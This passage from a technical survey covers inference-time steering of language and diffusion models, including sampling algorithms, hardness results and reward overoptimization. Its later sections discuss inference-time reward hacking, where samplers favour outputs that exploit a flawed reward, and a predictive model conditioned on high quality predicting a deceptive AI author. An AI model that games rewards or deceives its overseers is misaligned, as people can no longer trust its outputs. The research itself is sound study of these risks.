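VGB's advantage also appeared with trained value networks. In the example with a, b and c, its samples had a lower KL divergence from the target than those of single-text guidance, and the gap widened as the length rose from 5 to 10 tokens.

In another test, delayed values arose naturally. The text consists of groups of four or five bits, and the last bit of each group is 0 if the earlier bits contain an even number of 1s. A text is valid only if every group ends in 0. A network easily learns to check a group's last bit, but takes much longer to learn the even-or-odd rule that predicts it one bit earlier. Until it does, single-text guidance gets each group wrong half the time, so it completes ten groups correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB erases the bad endings, and over much of training it found valid texts in less running time. Its advantage grew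 with text length.

To generate 32-token English sentences without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues set ĥ by hand instead of training a value network. A prefix of length t gets α^(T−t) if it contains no "e" and 0 otherwise, where α is a guess at the base model's chance of avoiding the letter at each token. In single-text guidance, α cancels and the method reduces to ordinary masking. In VGB, α affects how often the algorithm erases tokens. Across a broad range of α, VGB's sentences were more probable under a larger language model than those from masking, and an AI judge rated them more coherent.

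The gains on code were smaller. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target length distribution better, with an error of 70 against 92. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the tests and on the number of distinct tests.

These experiments used short texts and small models. The implementation also stopped at the first finished text instead of letting the walk settle, which can bias the output. In the example with a, b and c, the resulting distance from the target, calculated exactly, is below 0.02 at any length, compared with 0.55 for single-text guidance at 1,000 tokens. Other errors in ĥ could produce a larger bias.

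### One-step errors and the cost of correcting them

Zhu and Lu measure how far ĥ is from satisfying the backward recursion. Their Bellman error, here written η, is the smallest number such that ĥ(x_t) and the base model's average of ĥ(x_{t+1}) always agree within a factor of 1 + η. They prove that the output distribution of single-text guidance is within total variation distance 2Tη of the target. This bound is informative only if η is below 1/(2T). In the example with a, b and c, η is at least 0.05, so at 1,000 tokens the bound is 100 or more, while the actual distance is 0.55.

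For SMC with the base model as the proposal, they prove that the following number of particles is enough to come within δ of the target:

N = L⁶ T (1 + η)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

L is the largest factor by which ĥ can change in one step. The theorem requires L to be finite, so it does not cover hard constraints, where ĥ can drop to zero. They also prove that, in the worst case, any sampler needs a number of steps at least proportional to (1 + η)^(2T/3) to get within 1/3 of the target. This bound applies to samplers that may draw next tokens from the base model and evaluate ĥ at any prefix, but may return only a text whose prefixes they have all visited. The table compares the factors that depend on η for T = 100.

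| One-step error η | Factor in the lower bound | Factor in the sufficient number of particles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.07 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 3.9 trillion |

The theorem guarantees nothing with fewer particles than the last column lists, but SMC may not need the trillions shown at η = 0.05. Even at η = 0.001, with L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 58,000 particles, while the experiments described earlier mostly used between 4 and 64. The way the factors scale is more useful than these counts. If η is of order 1/T, both factors stay bounded as texts get longer, so SMC needs only polynomial work.

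The lower bound is consistent with VGB's guarantee because the bound relies on cases where one-step errors accumulate. Errors that all go in the same direction can multiply to (1 + η)^T. In the delayed example, η is 0.86 at any length, but the errors cancel, so ĥ stays within a factor of 1.86 of the truth. VGB's guarantee depends on this overall error, so VGB needs only polynomial time there. A one-step error of 1/T always meets VGB's condition, since (1 + 1/T)^T is less than e.

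Zhu and Lu also correct single-text guidance with a Metropolis–Hastings step. At each position, the sampler draws M candidates from the base model and picks one in proportion to ĥ. It keeps a running product w of the chosen candidate's ĥ divided by the average ĥ of the M candidates, which records how strongly guidance favoured the text. It then replaces the current text x with the new text x' with probability

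min(1, [exp(r(x')/β)/w'] / [exp(r(x)/β)/w])

The candidate averages are noisy, but the correction is still exact because w is computed from the same averages that guided the choice. When η is of order 1/T, the number of rounds grows with log(1/δ), while the particle bound for SMC grows with 1/δ. The proof uses about T² candidates per position, so the total work is about T³, as for VGB.

Replacing whole texts works only when guided and target texts overlap. In the example with a, b and c, a sampler that evaluates all three tokens exactly would accept about 29% of proposals at 1,000 tokens, but only about one in 1,300 at 10,000. VGB avoids this drop by revising one token at a time.

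### Steering that amounts to codebreaking

All of these corrections rely on a reasonably accurate ĥ, but for some targets no fast algorithm can compute one. Let f be a one-way function, which, like the cryptographic hash in the previous section, is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Modern cryptography rests on the assumption that such functions exist. Suppose a language model writes a random key k and then f(k). Sampling from this model is easy, but steering it towards texts that end in a chosen string z requires finding a key with f(k) = z, which is infeasible. VGB could find such a key quickly if it had a fast estimate of h that was accurate to within a constant factor, so no such estimate can exist.

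Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove a similar result for diffusion models. The task is to sample a clean output given a noisy linear measurement of it, as when filling in the missing part of an image. Their first idea was a distribution over pairs of a key k and f(k), with f(k) as the measurement. However, a diffusion network must also supply the score of noisy data, and at medium noise levels that score could depend on many keys. If the network couldn't compute it, the example wouldn't show that steering is hard.

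They avoid this by encoding the bits of f(k) in the fine detail of the data. Each bit becomes a Gaussian number rounded to a grid, and the bit determines whether the grid is shifted by half a step. Strong noise blurs out the grid, leaving an ordinary Gaussian, whose score is simple. Under weak noise, rounding to the nearest grid point recovers the bit. A network of moderate size can therefore represent the score accurately at every noise level. This makes unconditional sampling provably fast, but sampling the posterior still requires inverting f.

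If one-way functions exist, posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, even with a generous error tolerance. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, as many candidates seem to, worst-case sampling time is exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is close to the best general method. Particle methods need more than polynomially many particles in these worst cases.

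### Which rewards are tractable

The hard cases depend on an unusual base model. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) instead ask which rewards are tractable for every base model with bounded outputs, assuming exact scores and β = 1.

Linear rewards, r(x) = v·x, are always tractable. Let the noisy state be √(1 − s²) times the clean output plus s times standard Gaussian noise. The score of the target at a noisy state x is then

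v/√(1 − s²) + [score of the base model at x + s²v/√(1 − s²)]

The sampler evaluates the base network at a shifted point and adds a constant vector. This is exact and needs no more network evaluations than ordinary sampling. But a trained network may be less accurate at the shifted points, and how score errors affect steering is still an open question.

For quadratic rewards, the sign matters. A reward of ½(v·x)² favours outputs far from zero along one direction. With z a standard Gaussian number, a standard identity gives

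exp(½(v·x)²) = E_z[exp(z v·x)]

The target is therefore a mixture of linearly steered distributions. The sampler draws z with the right probability and then steers with the linear reward z v·x. The same approach works for several directions, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of directions.

Sampling can be intractable with a negative quadratic reward, which favours outputs near zero along a direction, even when there is only one direction. The proof uses the partition problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the base model assigns each of the d numbers to a group by a fair coin flip, with x_i = 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The reward is −(d + 5)(w·x)², where w is the list, so an equal split has reward zero and any other split has reward at most −(d + 5). If an equal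 split exists, the target puts more than 99% of its probability on equal splits, and a sampler would find one almost immediately. The partition problem is NP-hard, so a fast sampler would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

A noisy linear measurement y produces exactly this kind of reward, since its log-likelihood is −(w·x − y)²/(2τ²) plus a constant. But the hard instances use exponentially large numbers, which correspond to extremely precise measurements. The theorem does not rule out a sampler whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the numbers, although Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely to exist. For measurements that are typical under the base model, the upper bound of Gupta and colleagues already shows that sampling with a single measurement is easy unless its noise is tiny.

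### Penalising distance instead of KL

The hardness comes partly from the KL penalty, which defines the target. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, compare it with a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance treats a distribution as a pile of samples and measures the smallest average squared distance that they must move to form another distribution. With λ as the weight on the penalty, the optimal rule is to draw y from the base model and move it to the point x that maximises

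r(x) − λ|x − y|²

Each sample can be moved independently, so no sampler has to find rare outputs or compute a normalising constant. If the reward is concave (it curves downwards everywhere), finding where to move each sample is a standard convex optimisation problem. The negative quadratic rewards that are hard under a KL penalty are concave, so they become easy.

| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
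|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tractable | Tractable |
| Negative quadratic, even along one direction | Hard in the worst case | Tractable |
| Convex, depending on only a few directions | Tractable | Tractable |
| Positive quadratic along many directions | Hard in the worst case | Hard in the worst case |

The KL and Wasserstein penalties produce very different outputs. In the paper's example, the base model has equal clusters at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With β = 1, the KL target keeps about 11% of its probability in the left cluster and shifts that cluster's centre to about −1.5. With λ = 0.15, the Wasserstein rule moves each sample y to 1 + y/2. Half the outputs then form a cluster around 0, where the base model's density is only about 3% of its peak.

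For images, this could be a serious drawback. The base model does not affect the result after it has drawn y, so the optimisation may turn an image into one the model would almost never produce. Small changes to pixels can also raise a neural network's score without improving the picture, and a penalty on squared pixel distance does little to prevent them. A learned image reward is not concave, so the guarantee for concave rewards does not apply.

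### What worst-case results imply in practice

A worst-case theorem shows that no method is fast on every instance in a class, but ordinary problems may be much easier. Diffusion sampling without a reward is an example. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (Xun and Price, 2026) proves that for outputs with d coordinates, some distributions require about √d evaluations of an approximate score, up to logarithmic factors, even to get within a total variation distance of 0.99. For the 65,536 coordinates of FLUX's starting noise, √d is 256, but practical samplers often produce good images in a handful of steps. Images evidently have more helpful structure than the hard distributions in the proof, which consist of many separate clusters and force the sampler to search for the few noise levels at which the score reveals where the clusters are.

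Restricting the base distribution can also make posterior sampling tractable. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price) requires it to be log-concave, at least locally. A log-concave distribution has a single peak, so a sampler that follows the score cannot get stuck at the wrong one. A photograph with a small missing patch may come close to this condition because the visible part largely determines the rest, but a photograph missing half the scene probably does not.

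The hard cases look less artificial when the reward checks an answer. If the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, sampling from the posterior at low temperature means finding a proof. A sampler that was fast for every such reward could quickly solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. Steering a language model towards correct solutions of hard problems can therefore be as difficult as solving them, unless the base model or ĥ already contains most of the solution.

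The theorems also affect how much a developer can conclude from a successful test. If a sampler fails to invert f, the developer can see this immediately from the reward, because the outputs do not match the measurement, but the reward does not show whether the sampler has missed a cluster, as in the earlier DPS example.

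## When the posterior is the wrong target

Sampling exactly from p* would remove all the approximation errors described so far, but the outputs could still be bad. Suppose a base model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a bad one 49.9% of the time, and confident padding the remaining 0.1%. A flawed reward model scores good answers 1, bad answers 0 and padding 2. At β = 0.1, p* assigns 97.8% of its probability to padding. Soft best-of-N approaches this distribution as the number of draws, N, grows.

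| Draws N | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| Exact target | 2% |

Ten draws rarely include any padding, so the flaw in the reward stays hidden until extra computation brings the sampler closer to its target. If quality falls as the sampler improves, the developer needs a different reward, temperature or penalty, because improving the sampler further will make the outputs worse.

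### A proxy treated as evidence

The factor exp(r/β) treats every point of reward as equally strong evidence that an output is good, even at the top of the scale, where the reward model has seen few examples. Extreme scores should be discounted because they tend to overstate quality. If an output's score is V + X, where its true quality V and the reward model's error X are independent standard normal variables, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth.

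Reward errors that are independent of quality do not lower average quality, but they move the target further from the base model. With r = V + X, the factor exp(r/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so as long as Z is finite, the target reweights V exactly as a perfect reward would. In the normal example, average quality rises by 1/β with or without the errors, but the errors double the divergence from the base model, from 1/(2β²) to 1/β². Quality can fall only if the errors depend on it, as they do with padding.

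Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller proxies on its labels and then optimised against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the curve a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model.

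Khalaf and colleagues set out to show that such patterns are general. They rank outputs by proxy score, so that an output's rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model. They prove that for methods that steadily shift probability towards higher ranks, including best-of-N and exponential reweighting, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimisation gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is the "hacking threshold".

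The theorem as stated is too general, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for the top 0.1% of outputs, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This is 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N and exponential reweighting if quality changes direction at most once as a function of rank. Without that assumption, a developer can't be sure that the first decline marks the best setting.

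The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the peak in true reward using a sample of outputs whose true rewards are known. It can tune N, the temperature of soft best-of-N, or the average number of draws in Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks the number of candidates at random. When the reward is the rank, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 of the minimum possible for the average reward it reaches. A developer can therefore use Best-of-Poisson to approximate the exponential target at many temperatures without training a model for each.

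### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits how far a model drifts from the base model, but it may not limit the harm from a flawed reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average reward and any limit above zero on KL divergence from the base model, some distribution reaches that average within that limit.

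The proof moves a little probability onto very extreme outputs. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A model that exceeds t with probability 10/t has an average reward at least 10 higher. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the divergence is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50.

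If the extreme scores come from errors, almost all of this model's outputs are no better than before, and its average quality hardly changes despite the huge gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a heavy-tailed reward, the exponential target p* also does not exist, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every temperature, which makes Z infinite. Real models generate texts of limited length, so their rewards are bounded and p* exists, but a few extreme outputs can hold nearly all of its probability.

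Conditioning on a high score fails in the same way. Suppose the score is quality plus an independent error, where quality is standard normal and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Among outputs that score above 100, average quality is only about 0.03, because a score that high is far more likely to come from a huge error than from huge quality. If the error is also standard normal, average quality among those outputs is about 50.

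Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that Starling scored at 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13 from Llama. The scores therefore appear to be light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too.

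That evidence covers two fairly small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. They add that many policies score well, so training may not find the extreme, low-divergence one. Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tail problem but not the padding problem, which occurred even though the highest score was only 2.

### Milder reweighting and calibration

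*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the harm from a flawed reward using the fact that best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is ε, its mean squared error on best-of-N's outputs is at most Nε², so its average error on them is at most ε√N. Increasing N makes the draws more likely to include a good output but loosens this bound.

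Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N's shortfall from the ideal can scale as ε^(2/3), where ε is the error, whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.001 leads to a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best method. The exponential target can also fail to achieve the better rate, whatever the value of β.

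Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio q/p0 and so penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The optimal distribution is

p0(x) · max(0, r(x) − λ)/β

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the padding example, the best choice of β gives good answers 99.6% of the probability, while the best exponential target, at β = 0.32, gives them 91.8%. The choice of β still matters, because at β = 0.001 the linear rule puts all its probability on padding.

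The InferenceTimePessimism sampler draws N outputs to estimate λ and then uses rejection sampling. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows, because β alone controls how cautious the sampler is. On grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) with the OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall.

Linear weights can be too cautious when the reward is accurate. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore choose a rule for each prompt from a family that includes both:

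weight = [1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α−1))

This weight approaches exp(r/β) as α approaches 1, and is linear in r at α = 2. At β = 0.1, the exponential rule gives an output with reward 1 about 148 times the weight of an output with reward 0.5. The ratio is 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

The algorithm sets α by measuring how closely the best scores for a prompt cluster near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if many outputs score near the top of a scale from 0 to 1. Kwa and colleagues use the term for almost the opposite case, in which enormous scores are rare, so the two results concern different situations.

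The experiments combined three base models with four reward models on two mathematics tests and a set of multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-N and its soft version often lost accuracy at large N, and the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both approaches in some combinations and roughly matched the better one in others. Its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws. It also relies only on proxy scores, so it cannot distinguish a group of excellent answers from one of overrated answers.

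We can make that distinction using known correct answers. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use a more general target, the product of several models' probabilities, each raised to its own power. They choose the powers using 200 GSM8K questions with known answers. One model writes the candidate answers, and the combined score is used to select among them. The table shows average accuracy on the other 1,119 questions, with between 20 and 200 candidates.

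| Model writing the candidates | One sample | Strongest best-of-N baseline | Calibrated sampling | Highest calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Calibration gains only one to three points over the strongest best-of-N baseline for the three weaker models, and nothing for Phi-3.5. All four sets of calibrated powers give Phi-3.5 the most weight, so much of the improvement over a single sample comes from using a stronger model to score a weaker model's answers.

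In a separate test on multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues used an artificial reward with adjustable accuracy. When the reward was right less often than random guessing, its calibrated weight became negative, so a high reward counted as evidence against an answer. No fixed positive temperature, however large, allows this.

### What the base model cannot supply

Even a perfect reward only reweights what the base model can produce. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) explicitly assumes that the base model gives a good response to almost every prompt with probability at least γ. Then (1/γ) log(1/δ) draws are enough to include a good response with probability 1 − δ. For a 99% chance, that is about 46 draws if γ is 10%, but about 4.6 million if γ is one in a million.

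More computation cannot fully make up for a weak base model if the reward is imperfect. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base model p0 covers the desired distribution π by the coverage coefficient C, the average of π(x)/p0(x) over samples from π. If only one answer is acceptable, C is 1 divided by its probability under the base model. They prove that for any selection method, there are cases where the average true reward is at least ¼ε√C lower than π's, where ε is the reward model's error. If the answer's base probability is one in a million and ε is 0.001, the shortfall can be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

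This happens because testing a reward model on the base model's outputs barely measures its accuracy on rare answers. A reward model could be completely wrong about an answer that appears once in a million texts, and this would add only one millionth to its mean squared error. Lowering β makes rare answers more likely under the target, but the reward model is least tested on those answers.

The target also inherits flaws from the base model that the reward does not measure. Suppose 90% of the programs a base model writes have a security hole, and the reward only checks whether a program passes its tests. If secure and insecure programs pass equally often, conditioning on success leaves the share with the hole at 90%. The share could rise if insecure programs are simpler and pass more often. A developer who wants secure programs has to include security in the reward or change the base model.

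### Alignment by conditioning

Some researchers think the prior's influence could be a safety advantage. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what the world would contain, given certain observations. A developer might condition the model on a careful human researcher having written a paper, and have it predict the text. The model would apply its knowledge of how people work, without having to pursue a goal of its own.

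The paper's main argument in favour is that prediction is a simple objective, so it should be easier to train a model that really is a predictor than to train an agent that reliably has the intended goals. The paper describes careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman abilities from predictive models.

Conditioning on high quality can also cause a serious problem. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a text having been written by an advanced AI system. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance of writing a paper as good as the developer asks for, and a person has a one-in-a-million chance, then conditioning on that quality raises the probability of an AI author to 99%. If the model also assigns a high probability to such an AI being deceptive, an accurate prediction may include the deception. This can happen without any sampling error,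 because an AI is the most probable source of work that good.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that make a human author more likely, such as an early date or a world in which AI development has stopped. Making a human author likely becomes harder the further the requested work exceeds human ability. The approach also relies on the model treating the observations as real, when it might instead infer that someone made them up.

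A prediction can also change the event it is about. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that when published forecasts affect the outcome, standard rules for rewarding accuracy generally fail to make forecasters report what they believe. Rewarding accurate predictions may therefore not be enough to keep a model a neutral predictor once people act on its outputs.

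It is also unclear whether fine-tuning produces a conditioned predictor. The optimum of KL-penalised training has the form of a posterior, but so does the output distribution of a deceptive agent, given a suitable reward. The form alone is therefore no evidence that a fine-tuned model still works by predicting human text. That depends on how the network generalises, which the target distribution does not determine.

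### Conditioning on luck

Agents raise a different problem, because their tools, users and surroundings may respond at random. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. The base model picks each half the time, and β = 1. Reweighting whole trajectories gives the sure choice a weight of e, or 2.72, and the gamble a weight of

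0.05 · e^10 + 0.95 · e^0 ≈ 1,102

Under the target, 99.8% of trajectories therefore include the gamble, and it pays off in 99.9% of those. An agent can copy how often the target chooses the gamble, but not how often the gamble pays off. In the real environment, the agent's average reward is about 0.50, less than the base model's 0.75.

Levine's remedy is to let the approximating distribution q change only the agent's own choices, not the environment's probabilities. Minimising KL(q, p*) under this restriction changes how the agent values an action. If V is the value of the state that follows, the two rules are

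reweighting everything: value of action = β log E[exp(V/β)]

environment held fixed: value of action = E[V]

where E averages over the environment's responses. In both cases the agent then chooses actions with probability proportional to p0(action) · exp(value/β). In the example, the restricted rule values the sure choice at 1 and the gamble at 0.5, so it picks the sure choice 62% of the time and earns 0.81 on average. It prefers the sure choice at every temperature, whereas reweighting everything favours the gamble whenever β is below about 7.3.

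Policy gradient training with a KL penalty makes this correction automatically, because it samples from the real environment and the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio between the trained and base models. Its optimum is therefore the restricted solution rather than the posterior over whole trajectories, although the two are identical for text. Fine-tuning only on successful runs does not make the correction, because if success means a reward of 10, every run in the training data is a gamble that won.

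The critique by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu still applies when the environment is held fixed, because a rule based on expected reward rarely selects the unknown action in their example, whose reward is either always 2 or always −2.

The exponential average would encourage the agent to try this action. At β = 1, the average of e² and e⁻² is 3.76, more than the 2.72 for an action that always gives a reward of 1. Optimism is useful here because the agent can learn an unknown fact and use it again, but it cannot make a lucky draw repeat. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a modified framework that is optimistic about the agent's uncertainty over its environment explores efficiently. The agent therefore has to distinguish what it doesn't know from what is random, and a reward on finished trajectories does not provide that distinction.

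Plain text generation involves no randomness from outside the model. Where such randomness exists, reweighting it is legitimate when whoever runs the sampler controls it, as with diffusion noise, or can discard failures without consequence. Neither condition holds when a language model queries a live database or talks to a customer, even though it still writes its messages one token at a time.

### Agents that can try again

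In Agentic Monte Carlo, the particle method for closed models, Hwang and colleagues allow for tools that respond at random. However, their proof that the posterior is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning lets the trained distribution vary over whole trajectories, without holding the environment's probabilities fixed. With random tools, no real agent can match that posterior.

This is less harmful in their setup, which runs 15 trajectories in simulated environments and keeps the one with the highest reward. An agent that tries the 5% gamble 15 times and keeps the best result has a 54% chance of winning at least once, for an average reward of 5.4. Gambling is then the right choice, but it is wrong if every attempt spends real money or sends a message that the agent cannot take back. Copying a promising run also requires restoring the environment to an earlier state, which is possible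 in a simulator but usually not on a live website.

The value network introduces a subtler bias. Hwang and colleagues train it to predict the plain future reward, which would average over random tool responses correctly. But for each training task they keep only the best of three sampled runs, or of eight for the crafting tasks. If all three runs took the gamble, the kept run would win 14% of the time and earn 1.4 on average, which makes the gamble look better than the sure reward of 1. They describe this selection as an approximation to the soft value, so it overvalues lucky outcomes in the same way.

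Their scores for GPT-5.1 show how much of the gain comes from being able to choose among finished runs.

| Task | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting (TextCraft) | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Choosing the best of 15 independent runs accounts for most of the improvement on shopping and science. Resampling made the result on crafting worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at crafting that its runs varied too little for the value network to learn from, and the network discarded some promising runs. They prove, for a simple case with an exact value function, that resampling raises the average reward of the runs, but they note that it may not raise the highest reward.

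These scores measure how well the method searches when it can observe the reward of every run and discard all but one, not how well an agent would perform with a single attempt. To test for optimism about luck, a developer could let the value network choose actions, run each one once in an environment with fresh randomness, and compare the average result with the network's predictions.
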